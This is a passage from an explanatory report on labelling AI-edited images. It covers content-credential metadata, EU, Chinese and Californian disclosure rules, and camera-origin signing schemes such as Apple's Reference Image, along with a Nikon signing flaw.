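| Invented brick texture | Up to 100% | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Rarely |
| Added mayor | 0.2% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, unless the caption explains it |

Labelling any AI use is easy to automate, because software only has to record which tool somebody used. But using AI to remove the speck would get the same label as using it to add the mayor, and cutting her out of another photograph and pasting her in by hand would get no label. That is acceptable if the label only reports AI use, but not if viewers take a missing label to mean that the picture is genuine.

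If labels depend on pixel count, the wall gets one and the mayor, who takes up only 100 by 250 pixels, does not. With a threshold of 0.1%, the mayor would get a label and the speck would not, but the wall would still get one. This threshold would also miss a "1" on a placard changed to a "7", which might take 30 by 50 pixels. That is 1,500 pixels, fewer than the 1,600 in the speck, so any threshold low enough to label the false number would also label the speck.

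A rule about what the picture shows gives the right answer for both the speck and the mayor. The bricks are harder because they don't matter in a news story about the protest but could mislead a surveyor looking for cracks, and the upscaling software has no information about who will use the picture. The rule would also require a label if someone added a dragon to the town hall roof, though hardly anyone would be fooled.

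IPTC's vocabulary already contains a simple version of this rule. The value "algorithmically-altered media" covers corrections that leave the main content unchanged, such as sharpening. One example in IPTC's guidance is noise reduction in Google Photos, which qualifies whether or not the tool uses generative AI. Software can apply the value automatically because the choice depends on the type of tool, not on the result. This should work for most holiday pictures, but it fails if a noise-reduction model turns a blurred number plate into a sharp, incorrect one.

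Asking whether an edit would mislead viewers comes closest to the purpose of a label, and it would leave the dragon unlabeled. But the answer depends on the caption and the audience. The mayor's picture might be harmless with the caption "If only she had come" and deceptive if reposted without it. The same file would then need a label in one post but not the other, so a platform would have to judge every post separately.

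A platform could combine these rules by leaving dust removal and noise reduction unlabelled, labelling the use of tools that add or replace objects, and having a person decide whether a picture is misleading when someone complains. This would still go wrong if someone used the dust-removal tool to erase a decimal point from a placard, but it would avoid most labels on harmless retouching.

### A real event with garbled signs

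On 29 April 2026, the Scottish National Party (SNP) and Scotland's first minister, John Swinney, posted a picture that is hard to classify under any of these rules. It showed Swinney and supporters beneath a digital billboard about lowering bills. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* reports that the writing on some supporters' signs looked distorted, several faces were blurred and a few bodies seemed to merge. At least two dozen social media users questioned whether the picture was genuine or AI-generated.

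The event was real. Press agency photographs and one posted by an SNP communications officer show a very similar scene, with readable signs and a darker billboard. The party told Full Fact that it had quickly edited the picture to bring out the billboard, which bright sunlight had obscured, and that the people were "100% real". It did not specifically say whether it had used AI.

A platform that labels any AI use would therefore need the file's edit history. The damage to the signs suggests the tool changed much more than the billboard, as an image generator might when asked for one improvement. If so, AI could have generated nearly all the pixels in a picture that still shows the same politician, supporters and slogan. Whether the edit changed what the picture shows depends on how much the supporters' faces and the words on their signs matter to the person judging it.

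Viewers who took the picture at face value would have been right about nearly everything except the brightness of the billboard. Those who noticed the defects were more likely to conclude, wrongly, that AI had invented the scene. The label "AI-generated" would have encouraged that conclusion, while omitting a label would have left the defects unexplained. A better label would have described the picture as a photograph of a real event, edited to brighten the billboard, and linked to the original. The party could also have avoided the confusion by posting the original.

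### What an edit record can express

A C2PA record has room for most of that notice. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide for developers and platforms, describes the relevant entries. A platform could read them in this order:

1. Check the first action. "Created" means that the software started something new, and "opened" means that it started from an existing file.
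2. If the action is "opened", find the earlier file's record and repeat the check, until the trail reaches a camera, a generator or a file without a record.
3. For each later edit, read the tool, the time and the digital source type.
4. Check whether the record gives the area that the edit changed.

The history of PetaPixel's beach photograph could be traced back only to the film scan, which had no provenance record. A platform could then label the photograph as a picture of unknown origin edited with AI, which is less reassuring than "captured with a camera" but much more accurate than "Made with AI".

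In one of C2PA's examples, someone used AI to remove a tree from the background of a picture. The record gives the position of a 415 by 390 pixel rectangle, about 1.3% of a 12-megapixel picture, and a description of what was there. A platform could outline this area on the picture. Records for video and audio can also include times. Another example marks a speaker's face that AI replaced between 32.5 and 47 seconds into a recording, so a video player could show a notice for just those 14.5 seconds.

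The record can also include the AI model's name and the user's prompt. The prompt may be the best available evidence of intent, because it can distinguish "brighten the billboard" from "make the crowd bigger" even if the same tool made both edits. But C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal information, so software companies have a good reason to leave them out.

Regions can also be missing or wrong. C2PA allows software to omit them, since some editing tools don't work within clear boundaries. Software might also record the area the user selected instead of the area that changed. For a picture like Swinney's, it could then mark the billboard and miss the damaged signs. IPTC warns that the coordinates in its own, separate system for marking regions become wrong if software crops a picture without updating them. If the same happened to an AI notice, a platform could outline the wrong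 person's face.

The source types are less precise than the regions. According to IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, IPTC replaced its value for minor human edits in September 2024 with "human-edited media", which covers both small and large edits. Some of the remaining values overlap. IPTC's guidance puts a deepfake video that combines a real actor with an AI model under "Created using Generative AI", but a voice clip made from an actor and a model under "Composite including generative AI elements".

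An example in C2PA's guide could also cause false labels. The guide's table reserves the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for material created entirely by AI, but in a later example, a program opens an existing file, enhances it with AI and records that value for the enhancement. This makes sense if the value describes only what the AI produced in that step. However, a platform that searches the file for the value without checking which step it belongs to would treat a slightly enhanced photograph as wholly AI-made. On YouTube, this mistake could lead to a label that the creator can't remove.

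### What a single label leaves out

Platforms often reduce an image's history to a yes or no. CEPIC, a picture industry association, quotes Pinterest as saying it may label an image when it detects that the image "has been generated or modified with AI". Viewers can't tell from that label whether a camera took the picture, what changed or where.

A platform that misreads provenance records could label even ordinary photographs as AI. In *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, Vít warns that X may label Pixel photographs as made with the help of AI when their owners have only pressed the shutter. Vít documents no specific case, but the error is plausible because every photograph from the Pixel 10's camera app has a C2PA record, and a platform that treated any such record as a sign of AI would label them all.

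Google Photos keeps more of the information. According to a Google help page, its "How this was made" section can list a picture's origin, AI edits, possible AI edits and other edits on separate lines. If someone removed a speck from a Pixel photograph with Magic Eraser, the section would read "Media captured with a camera" and "Edited with AI tools". These lines correct the main error in "Made with AI", but a photograph to which someone had added a mayor with AI could have the same two lines.

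Google Photos shows "May have been edited by AI tools" when another company's app doesn't record whether it used AI. The wording accurately reflects the gap in the record, but it could cast doubt on a photograph that somebody had only cropped. Similarly, Adobe explains that if a Photoshop user turns Content Credentials off during editing, the record will note that some edits may be missing, a warning too long for a label of two or three words.

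### Do finer labels help viewers?

In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested labels with three levels of detail on 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates. The basic label identified a picture as AI-generated. The next level added a description of the picture and the name of the AI model, and the most detailed label also included a warning that the picture might not accurately represent real events.

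On a five-point scale, participants rated the most detailed label 0.70 points clearer, 1.15 points more informative and 0.55 points more trustworthy than the basic one. The level of detail had no significant effect on how believable or manipulated the pictures seemed, or on whether participants would like, share or comment on them.

These results should reassure platforms that fear longer labels would put people off, but they offer little evidence about retouched photographs. AI had made all the labelled pictures from scratch, so the study couldn't test whether the extra detail corrects an exaggerated impression of how much AI had done. The most detailed label would also be the worst one to put on a real photograph by mistake, because it tells viewers to doubt the event as well as the picture.

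When Chen and colleagues asked participants about their preferences, 24% wanted to know whether AI had made the whole picture or only part of it, the distinction that matters for retouching. More participants (40%) emphasised technical details such as the name of the model.

There is less evidence on label wording. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rae, in which labels such as "AI-assisted" and "human-created" affected people's satisfaction and the creator's credibility, but not perceived originality or trustworthiness. They also cite Feng and colleagues (2023), who found that detailed provenance information lowered trust, particularly in potentially deceptive media. Lower trust is useful when a picture is deceptive, but not when someone has only removed a speck from an accurate one.

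None of this work compares "AI-generated" with "edited with AI" on the same retouched photograph. Researchers could test this by showing people a news photograph from which AI had removed a speck of dust, with either label, a note saying that AI had removed dust, or no label. They could then ask separately how much of the picture AI had made and whether the event had happened. Without such a test, it is reasonable to expect "edited with AI" to correct some of the exaggeration, but not to assume that viewers will trust the picture as much as an unlabelled one.

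*Can We Trust AI Labels?*, an article from the African media research centre DAIDAC, recommends separate labels for fully AI-generated content, AI-assisted content and minor AI edits. Mistakes between neighbouring categories would do less harm, since a retouched photograph might be wrongly labelled "AI-assisted" but not "AI-generated". But platforms would face more borderline cases, because they would have to set two boundaries instead of one.

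Detectors can't reliably choose between such categories when the metadata is missing. The tools in NewsGuard's audit disagreed widely about lightly edited photographs. A detector's score of 60% is normally an estimate of how likely it is that AI was involved, so a platform can't use it to tell how much of an image AI made.

Even accurate detail helps only the people who read it. Chen and colleagues showed the labels directly to their participants, but acknowledge that people can easily ignore labels on real platforms. They also cite research suggesting that warnings become less effective as users get used to them. According to Meta's figures, hardly anyone tapped its "AI info" label.

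This is a good reason to put the most important distinction in the visible label. "Edited with AI" is hardly longer than "AI-generated", and viewers can see without tapping it that AI may not have made the whole picture. It is a much weaker reason to discard the detailed record, which can be useful even if ordinary viewers never open it. Platform software could use the record to decide whether a picture needs a label, and a reviewer handling a photographer's complaint could check whether the edit covered a speck or a face. With a complete record of Swinney's picture, Full Fact could have found out whether AI had edited it without relying on the SNP.

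## Where do the laws draw the line between editing and generating?

Suppose a newspaper publishes a photograph of a town hall protest, and the only AI edit was the removal of a speck with a generative tool. European rules probably wouldn't require a label, but Chinese rules could require a platform to tell viewers that the picture is AI-generated.

### Europe's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that build AI tools, must put a machine-readable mark in the images, video, audio and text that their tools produce, and must give people a way to detect it. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes. Deployers are the people and organisations that use AI tools professionally, so this duty doesn't cover someone who retouches holiday pictures for fun.

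Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require platforms that only host other people's content to label it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Instagram, for example, does not have to label a photographer's upload. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks that identify AI content, but labels such as "AI info" are therefore largely the platforms' own choice. The EU's Digital Services Act does require the largest platforms to limit systemic risks such as disinformation, and labelling is one way to do that.

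Tools already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That extension did not cover the deepfake duty, and nobody has to label pictures from before August.

### Dust, drones and colour

The marking duty exempts AI that assists with standard editing and AI that does not substantially alter what the user supplied or its meaning. The European Commission's list of exempt edits includes removing dust spots caused by a dirty lens or sensor, correcting red-eye, sharpening, reducing noise and deleting backgrounds. A provider must mark a picture if AI removes, replaces or inserts people or objects in a way that changes its meaning, or if AI alters someone's skin colour or body shape.

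The exemption depends on the edit, not the tool. If a program can both remove dust from a picture and add a mayor to it, its maker has to mark only the picture with the added mayor. PetaPixel's beach photograph would need no mark if the imperfection was as trivial as dust, even though Generative Fill can also turn a dog into a kitten. The background removal that Instagram users blamed for their labels in September 2026 would normally be exempt too.

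This rule may be hard to automate. If the speck above the town hall was dust, removing it is exempt. If it was a police drone, removing it could change the picture's meaning, and the provider would have to mark the result. The tool might replace the same 1,600 pixels in both cases. The Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment, which a picture editor can make for one photograph but a company can't make by hand for millions of edits.

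The Commission's definition also fits poorly with some of its examples. It describes standard editing as work that "does not involve generating new content", yet the exempt list includes completing the edges of an image and colourising a black-and-white photograph, which both require an AI model to add details missing from the original. "New content" presumably means new information, not new pixels, so the test is close to whether an edit changes what the picture shows. As with the invented brick texture, the answer can depend on the viewer, since invented colours could mislead a historian trying to identify a soldier's uniform.

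The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exemptions mean.

### When a news photograph becomes a deepfake

The AI Act requires a visible label on deepfakes, which it defines as AI-generated or manipulated media that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Media can meet this definition even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone. Deployers must also consider children and other easily misled viewers who are likely to see it.

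Small changes usually don't make a photograph a deepfake, and the European Commission gives the example of removing a passer-by from the background. But it is stricter about journalism, where substantial AI edits to the background may affect whether people can judge a picture as authentic. A shoe company could probably remove a bystander from an advertisement without labelling it, but a newspaper would be taking a risk if it did the same to a picture of a protest, particularly if the size of the crowd was in dispute.

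The two European duties can therefore give different answers for the same edit. These are the likely results for the town hall photograph:

| AI edit | Hidden mark from the toolmaker | Visible label from the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a speck of dust | No | No |
| Removes a passer-by | Only if this changes the meaning | Possibly, because it is a news picture |
| Adds the mayor | Yes | Yes |
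| Adds a dragon to the roof | Yes | No, if nobody could take it for real |

When a visible label is required, viewers must be able to see it without searching. The Commission rules out notices placed under layers of menus. A newspaper that used AI to add a mayor to a photo could not rely on Meta's notice for AI-modified pictures, which appears in a post's options menu.

### "Generated", "modified" or just "AI"

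Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drafted for the Commission. The Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

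The code provides three icons, which show the letters "AI" alone, with the word "generated", or with the word "modified". In user tests across several EU countries, people found the versions with a word clearer and easier to notice. The code recommends adding the word and a description of what AI changed, such as a face, but it only requires signatories to show the letters. A newspaper could comply by putting the same two letters on a photograph with one altered face and on a scene that AI invented. The code therefore allows the kind of vague label that Meta adopted in 2024, although clearer icons are available free of charge.

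The code also sets no maximum error rate for detectors. Bontcheva and colleagues require toolmakers to show low error rates on both their own marked output and other material, before release and regularly afterwards, but companies can use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. One company might find a false positive rate of 0.01% on clean studio photographs, and another might find 1% on compressed screenshots. Both could call their rates low, but nobody could tell from the figures which detector was better because the tests differed.

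The code is more cautious about classifiers, which detect AI content without relying on a mark. According to the code, they are not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Companies may offer them as an extra, to find AI content that has lost its marks, and may restrict the results to verified experts. The error rates of classifiers on real news photographs justify that caution.

The code gives a photographer limited help against a wrong label. Publishers who sign it must review well-supported reports of incorrect labels and promptly fix any labels that break Article 50. But Article 50 requires labels on deepfakes and does not forbid labels on other pictures, so a publisher could argue that an unnecessary label on a real photograph breaks no rule. The procedure also covers only signatories' own labelling, so it would not help someone whose upload a platform had labelled by mistake.

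### China's three kinds of label

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, give platforms a much larger role. The measures require AI services to write a hidden label into the metadata of the files they produce, with a reference number and the provider's name or code. Some services must also add a visible label. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* explains that this duty goes back to rules from 2022, which the measures put into practice.

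The measures contain no exemption for dust removal or other small edits. They apply to content "generated or synthesized" with AI, and it is unclear whether this includes a photograph with one speck of dust removed. Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content*, a law firm's summary, describes the duty broadly, as covering content "edited" with AI. A cautious editing company would probably label the photograph.

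Platforms must check every upload, and the wording of their notice depends on what they find:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden AI label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the uploader declares AI | The content might be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects other signs of AI | The platform suspects that the content is AI-generated |

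This is better than a single label because viewers can tell a classifier's guess from a toolmaker's record. But the three notices show only how certain the platform is that AI was involved, not how much AI did. If the editing software wrote a hidden label into the protest photograph, the picture would get the most confident notice, although AI had changed only 0.013% of it. A fully generated image of an invented protest, with no metadata, might get only the "suspected" notice.

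The photographer could ask the AI service for a copy without a visible label. The service may agree after explaining the user's duties, and must keep records for at least six months. This option covers only visible labels. If the hidden label stayed in the file, the next platform would find it and add a visible notice again.

A wrong label can also spread between platforms through a file's metadata. Platforms have to record there whether they consider the content confirmed, possible or suspected AI, according to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content*. If one platform's classifier wrongly marked a real photograph as "suspected", a second platform that read the entry properly would repeat the suspicion. If the second platform checked only whether the file contained an AI label, it would tell viewers that AI had definitely generated the picture.

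### Does China ban wrong labels?

The Chinese rules forbid anyone to fabricate labels maliciously, or to harm other people's lawful rights through improper labelling. This is narrower than Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest when they describe the rules as penalising people who label human-made content as AI-generated.

Someone who put an AI label on a rival's genuine photograph to discredit it would break the first rule. A platform whose classifier mislabeled the photograph by accident probably would not. A photographer who lost work because of the mistake might have a claim under the second rule, which doesn't mention malice in the English translation. The measures leave penalties to other laws, so it is hard to predict what such a claim would achieve.

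Chinese lawyers have criticised this gap. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a law journal article on the labelling duty, lists missing remedies among the measures' defects and calls for principles on handling wrong labels. Zhang Jiyu, a law professor at Renmin University, made a more specific proposal in *明起AI生成内容必须“亮明身份”*, a Huanqiu news report published the day before the rules took effect. Zhang would let platforms act more strictly on confirmed AI content, but wants people to be able to contest a "suspected" label easily and not be seriously punished for getting one. In the same report, experts suggest that platforms publish how their detection works and data on their misjudgements.

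Zhang's proposal would address the cases where the platform is least certain. It would do less for the photographer with the speck, because the label would be "confirmed" and the photographer could not truthfully deny using AI.

### California's hidden data

California puts most of its requirements on large AI companies. Its AI Transparency Act covers image, video and audio services with more than a million monthly users, according to Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content*, a guide to the rules as of November 2026. Since 2 August 2026, these services have had to put hidden provenance data in every file, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. Platforms' duties begin on 1 January 2027.

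The start date was originally January 2026, but lawmakers postponed it in a 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853. The amendment also added duties for camera makers, which start in 2028, and for large platforms, which must let users see provenance data showing that AI generated or substantially altered a picture, or that a camera captured it. The word "substantially" should exclude the photograph with the missing speck, if platforms can tell from the data how large the edit was.

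The results for the speck, assuming it was dust, are roughly these:

| | Hidden mark or data | Visible notice |
|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Not required | Not required |
| **China** | Probably required | Required from the platform if it finds a hidden label |
| **California** | Probably required from a large AI service | The user's choice when exporting the file |

A company that sells the same editing software everywhere has a reason to write the hidden data into every file, including those edited in Europe. Europe's exemption would then make little difference to what the files contain.

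### Do the penalties encourage too many labels?

The European Commission's guidelines put the maximum fine for breaking Article 50 at €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its global turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Leaving out a required mark or label is clearly a breach, but adding an unnecessary one usually isn't.

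European law requires detection tools to reliably distinguish a company's AI output from other content, so a tool that often flagged untouched photographs could break the law. This offers some protection against factually wrong labels, but much less against a mark on a trivial edit, where the detector has correctly found that somebody used AI.

The cost rule for setting a classifier's threshold also shows what a company might do when it is unsure whether the law requires a label. Suppose a missing label would cost it €10,000 on average in fines and legal fees, and an unnecessary one would cost €500 in complaints. Labelling is cheaper whenever the probability that the law requires a label is above:

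500 ÷ (500 + 10,000) = 4.8%

The company would label a picture even if it was 95% sure it didn't have to. It wouldn't count the photographer's losses unless the photographer complained or took their business elsewhere.

If a newspaper expected an AI label on its front-page photograph to cost €20,000 in lost trust and subscriptions, the threshold would rise to 67%, and it would leave many doubtful cases unlabelled. Toolmakers are more likely to overlabel, because a hidden mark doesn't embarrass them and their customers may never notice it. A tool that marks everything is also simpler to build. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to put watermarking into the AI model itself, and a model that watermarks all its output will also watermark the patch that replaced the speck.

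The exemption lets the toolmaker leave a photographer's file unmarked but doesn't require it to. A platform that finds a mark may then show viewers an "AI" label that European law never required.

In August 2026, Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt objected to this kind of all-or-nothing mark, specifically the watermark that Anthropic had added to AI-generated text because of the EU rules. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) argues that a mark showing only that somebody used some AI groups people who write in a second language, and some disabled people, with those who use AI to deceive. His argument concerns text, but it applies equally well to a photographer who removes dust from an image.

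The Commission's guidelines partly address his point by exempting grammar correction, translation and some assistive technologies. But the exemptions help only if companies leave the mark off exempt work, which is difficult if the model adds it automatically.

Regulators have good reasons to worry more about missing labels. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argues that Europeans have a right to know whether AI made or altered what they see, and that "transparency is how we protect trust", as quoted in eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a senior Chinese internet regulator similarly calls the use of AI to fabricate and spread false information a common global challenge.

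These arguments support hidden marks more strongly than visible labels. An unnecessary hidden mark does little harm to a photograph's credibility until somebody displays the mark without explanation, and investigators may need it if the picture later becomes important. A visible "AI" label on a photograph edited only to remove a speck can mislead people immediately.

It is too early to tell whether the European rules have produced more wrong labels, since older tools only had to comply from December. But regulators could reduce the risk without weakening the marking duty by requiring the word "modified" on partly edited pictures, instead of recommending it, and by asking companies to publish false positive rates measured on the same set of real photographs.

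## Would labelling camera-made pictures work better?

A platform could label only photographs that demonstrably came from a camera, instead of looking for AI. Instagram would then never have put "Made with AI" on Pete Souza's basketball photograph. It also couldn't have confirmed that the photograph was real, because it was shot on film and film cameras can't attach a digital signature.

### How a camera signs a picture

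A camera-origin label depends on a digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. With C2PA, the process has four steps:

1. The camera stores a secret key, and a certificate from the manufacturer links the matching public key to a genuine camera.
2. When someone takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one pixel changes. It then signs the hash with the secret key.
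3. If someone edits the picture, the hash changes. The editing software records the edit, calculates a new hash and signs a new record that refers back to the old one.
4. The platform recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and certificates, and follows the records back to the camera. If the chain is complete and the edits are minor, it shows the label.

The third step matters because newspapers rarely publish a file straight from the camera. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* notes that photo editors routinely crop pictures, correct the exposure and add captions. These edits change the file's fingerprint even though they don't change the facts of the scene. Without signed edits, most genuine news photographs would fail the check.

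A complete chain shows that a particular kind of device produced the original file and that the later changes are on record, but not that the scene was genuine. Someone could pay actors, write a false caption, or display an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photograph the screen. The signature on the screen photograph would be valid because the camera did capture that light. A picture captured with a camera may also contain AI-generated content, since some phones now generate detail when people zoom in.

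### The case for starting with real pictures

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made the best-known argument for this approach in a post about the trends he expected in 2026. According to Engadget's *Instagram chief*, he predicted that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, had made much the same case to publishers. His *C2PA and Media Provenance updates* (2025) describes detecting AI-made news as an arms race with no end in sight.

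The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, says detection could become an arms race, because a tool that can recognise the features of a fake can probably also help someone erase them. A signature check doesn't have this weakness, because its result doesn't depend on how realistic generated pictures become. A forger has to steal a key or trick a camera to pass it.

The approach also avoids false positives in the strict sense, since no picture gets an AI label. In the earlier example with a million uploads, a detector with a 1% false positive rate put AI labels on 9,500 authentic items. A camera-origin system would label none of those items as AI, though it would leave many real pictures without any label.

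"More practical" is a fair description of checking a camera's signature, but less so of everything the check depends on. A platform can run a classifier on any file today, whereas a signature has to be added by the camera and stay intact through every program and website the file passes through. Mosseri's proposal also leaves much of the work to camera makers. In BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting ‘real media’ rather than AI content*, he still calls for clear labels on AI content, along with authentication at capture and more information about who is posting.

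### Labels and cameras in December 2026

Instagram now has labels for both AI-generated and camera-made content. AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026) reports that the "Captured with a camera" label identifies content Instagram has verified as camera-made, including content with minor edits. YouTube introduced a similar label in October 2024 for videos with an unbroken C2PA record from the camera and no significant changes to the picture or sound.

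Allowing minor edits again raises the problem of deciding which edits count as minor. Under Instagram's disclosure rules, cropping, trimming and changing the brightness are minor even when done with AI. AiSeek doesn't mention removing a speck with a generative tool. If a photographer lost the camera-origin label for doing that, the mistake would be milder than a false "Made with AI" label, because viewers would see no label instead of a wrong one. How much milder depends on how common camera-origin labels are, as discussed below.

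Relatively few cameras can produce the necessary record. Women's Agenda's *Phones could soon prove photos are real* mentions Google's recent phones and standalone cameras from Nikon, Sony and Canon. Samsung's Galaxy S25 can record the use of AI in a picture but can't produce a record for ordinary photos. Even a signed picture may lose its record before it reaches viewers, as The Washington Post's test video did.

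### Apple's digital negative

In September 2026 Apple introduced Reference Image, a camera mode for the main sensor of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max that takes a different approach from C2PA. Apple (2026) objects that a C2PA record can be compromised anywhere in the editing chain without viewers being able to tell, and that other systems sign a picture only after software has processed it. With those systems, an attacker who controls the phone's operating system could therefore replace the picture before the camera signs it.

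In Apple's system, the sensor itself signs the raw pixel data immediately after capture. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, describes the process in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), following a briefing from the company. He says each sensor generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the secret key. When the user chooses the new mode, the sensor restarts in a state where it can't alter pixels. The phone's security chip signs details such as the zoom, and the phone stores the result as a "digital negative".

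Raw sensor data must be processed to become a viewable picture. If the photographer wants one, the phone sends the data to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, do the minimum processing and sign the result. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that outside experts can inspect the software that does this.

Apple's system also narrows down when a picture was taken. The phone collects a signed time from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and another after the capture. If the last time before the picture was 14:00 and the first one afterwards was 14:20, the picture was taken between those times. If the phone was offline from Monday to Thursday, the picture could be dated only to that period. Either range would expose someone who passed off a photograph from last year's war as new, unless they had just used the phone to photograph it on a screen.

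For retouched photographs, the most useful feature is that the user gets both an ordinary picture and a reference image. The photographer can use any tool to remove a speck from the ordinary picture, and the speck remains in the reference image. A viewer who can compare the two doesn't need a platform to decide whether the edit was minor. At least for photographs with a reference image, this avoids the errors in judging the size of an edit that have affected AI labels since 2024. People can currently switch between the two versions on the phone, and Gregory reports that Apple has promised viewing software from other companies later.

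Many important photographs won't have a label. Photographers tend not to use systems that require extra steps, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026), a summary of a PetaPixel article. Apple's system requires them to choose the mode before the shot and develop the negative afterwards. A press photographer may make a habit of this, but a passer-by who sees an explosion probably won't think of it in time.

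Apple supplements its signatures, which are either valid or not, with a probabilistic check. Gregory explains that an AI model, whose workings Apple keeps secret, scores how closely the raw data resembles the output of an Apple sensor. If the scores for pictures from one sensor drift too far from the expected range, Apple can revoke all of that sensor's pictures. A false alarm would then discredit all of a photographer's reference images at once. The material described here includes no error rate from Apple for this check, so there is no way to estimate how often that might happen.

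It is also unclear whether the check can recognise a photograph of a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify this, although specialised camera apps have looked for such pictures for some time. Developers raised the same objection, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). A camera that measured distance could detect when everything in the frame lay on one flat surface, but this could also raise doubts about an honest photograph of a painting or poster.

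### The pug that passed

A camera can also sign an AI-generated picture when no screen is involved. In late August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III as part of a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera would sign a picture that included a frame from another camera that had no signing function. The feature was officially still in beta.

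The weakness was in the multiple exposure mode, which overlays one frame on another. If the new frame is almost black, the result is practically the old picture, but with a fresh signature. Adam Horshack, who discovered the flaw, went on to use it with a generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he did it:

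1. He converted the AI image into Nikon's raw file format.
2. He grafted the data onto a genuine raw file from a second Z6 III that had no C2PA certificate.
3. He used the multiple exposure mode to capture a picture based on that file.
4. The camera signed the result, which then passed validation.

The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, so it had none of the glare or visible pixels that might reveal a photo of a screen. Horshack didn't have to break the cryptography, because the camera's software let him sign the AI image with a genuine key.

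Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped more users from installing certificates. It later confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But revocation only works if other people's checking software looks up revoked certificates, because the signature on a falsified image is still mathematically valid. heise online's *Photo news* reports that some checking sites continued to accept the falsified images.

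The revocation also affected Nikon owners who had never forged anything, because a site that honoured it could no longer rely on the certificates behind their genuine pictures. Apple can revoke a single photograph, or everything from one sensor, which should harm fewer such owners. Signing at the sensor should also block Horshack's method, because the camera merges exposures after the signing.

False marks of authenticity may be much rarer than false AI labels, since a forger needs skill and a suitable camera. But noise reduction or compression can trigger a false AI label on any holiday snapshot, while a forger chooses which picture to forge and would rarely go to this trouble for a trivial one. A fake photo of an atrocity that a platform labels "Captured with a camera" could do more harm than thousands of sunset photos wrongly labelled as AI, so counting errors is a poor way to compare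 the two systems.

### What a missing label would suggest

As with unsigned political recordings, pictures without a camera-origin label would look more suspicious as the label spread. Suppose 5% of uploads are AI-made, none of those get a camera-origin label, and a share *s* of the authentic uploads do. The odds that an unlabelled picture is AI-made are:

odds without labels ÷ (1 − *s*)

Without any labels, the odds that a picture is AI-generated are 1 to 19. If half of the authentic pictures have a label, the odds for an unlabelled picture double to 2 to 19, a probability of 9.5%.

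| Share of authentic pictures with a camera-origin label | Probability that an unlabelled picture is AI-made |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

At today's low levels of adoption, a missing camera-origin label is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. At 99% adoption, it would be about as strong evidence as an AI label from the detector in the earlier example, whose labels were right 83% of the time. In a million uploads, 9,500 authentic pictures would still lack a camera-origin label and could come under suspicion, the same number that the detector wrongly flagged with its 1% false positive rate.

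These pictures would come disproportionately from people with older phones, people whose messaging app had stripped the metadata, and people who had avoided signing for their own safety. A viewer who knew that a picture came from a ten-year-old phone should ignore the missing label, because the phone could not have produced one, but someone scrolling through a feed usually doesn't know which phone took the picture. The problem would outlast the transition, according to Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS, who expects that a significant part of what people see online will always lack traceable provenance.

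People may also react more strongly than the arithmetic justifies. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed of pictures and videos. Participants rated how accurate and trustworthy each item seemed, then saw the same feed with provenance information and rated each item again. Some of the provenance records were incomplete or invalid, which sometimes led participants to disbelieve honest media.

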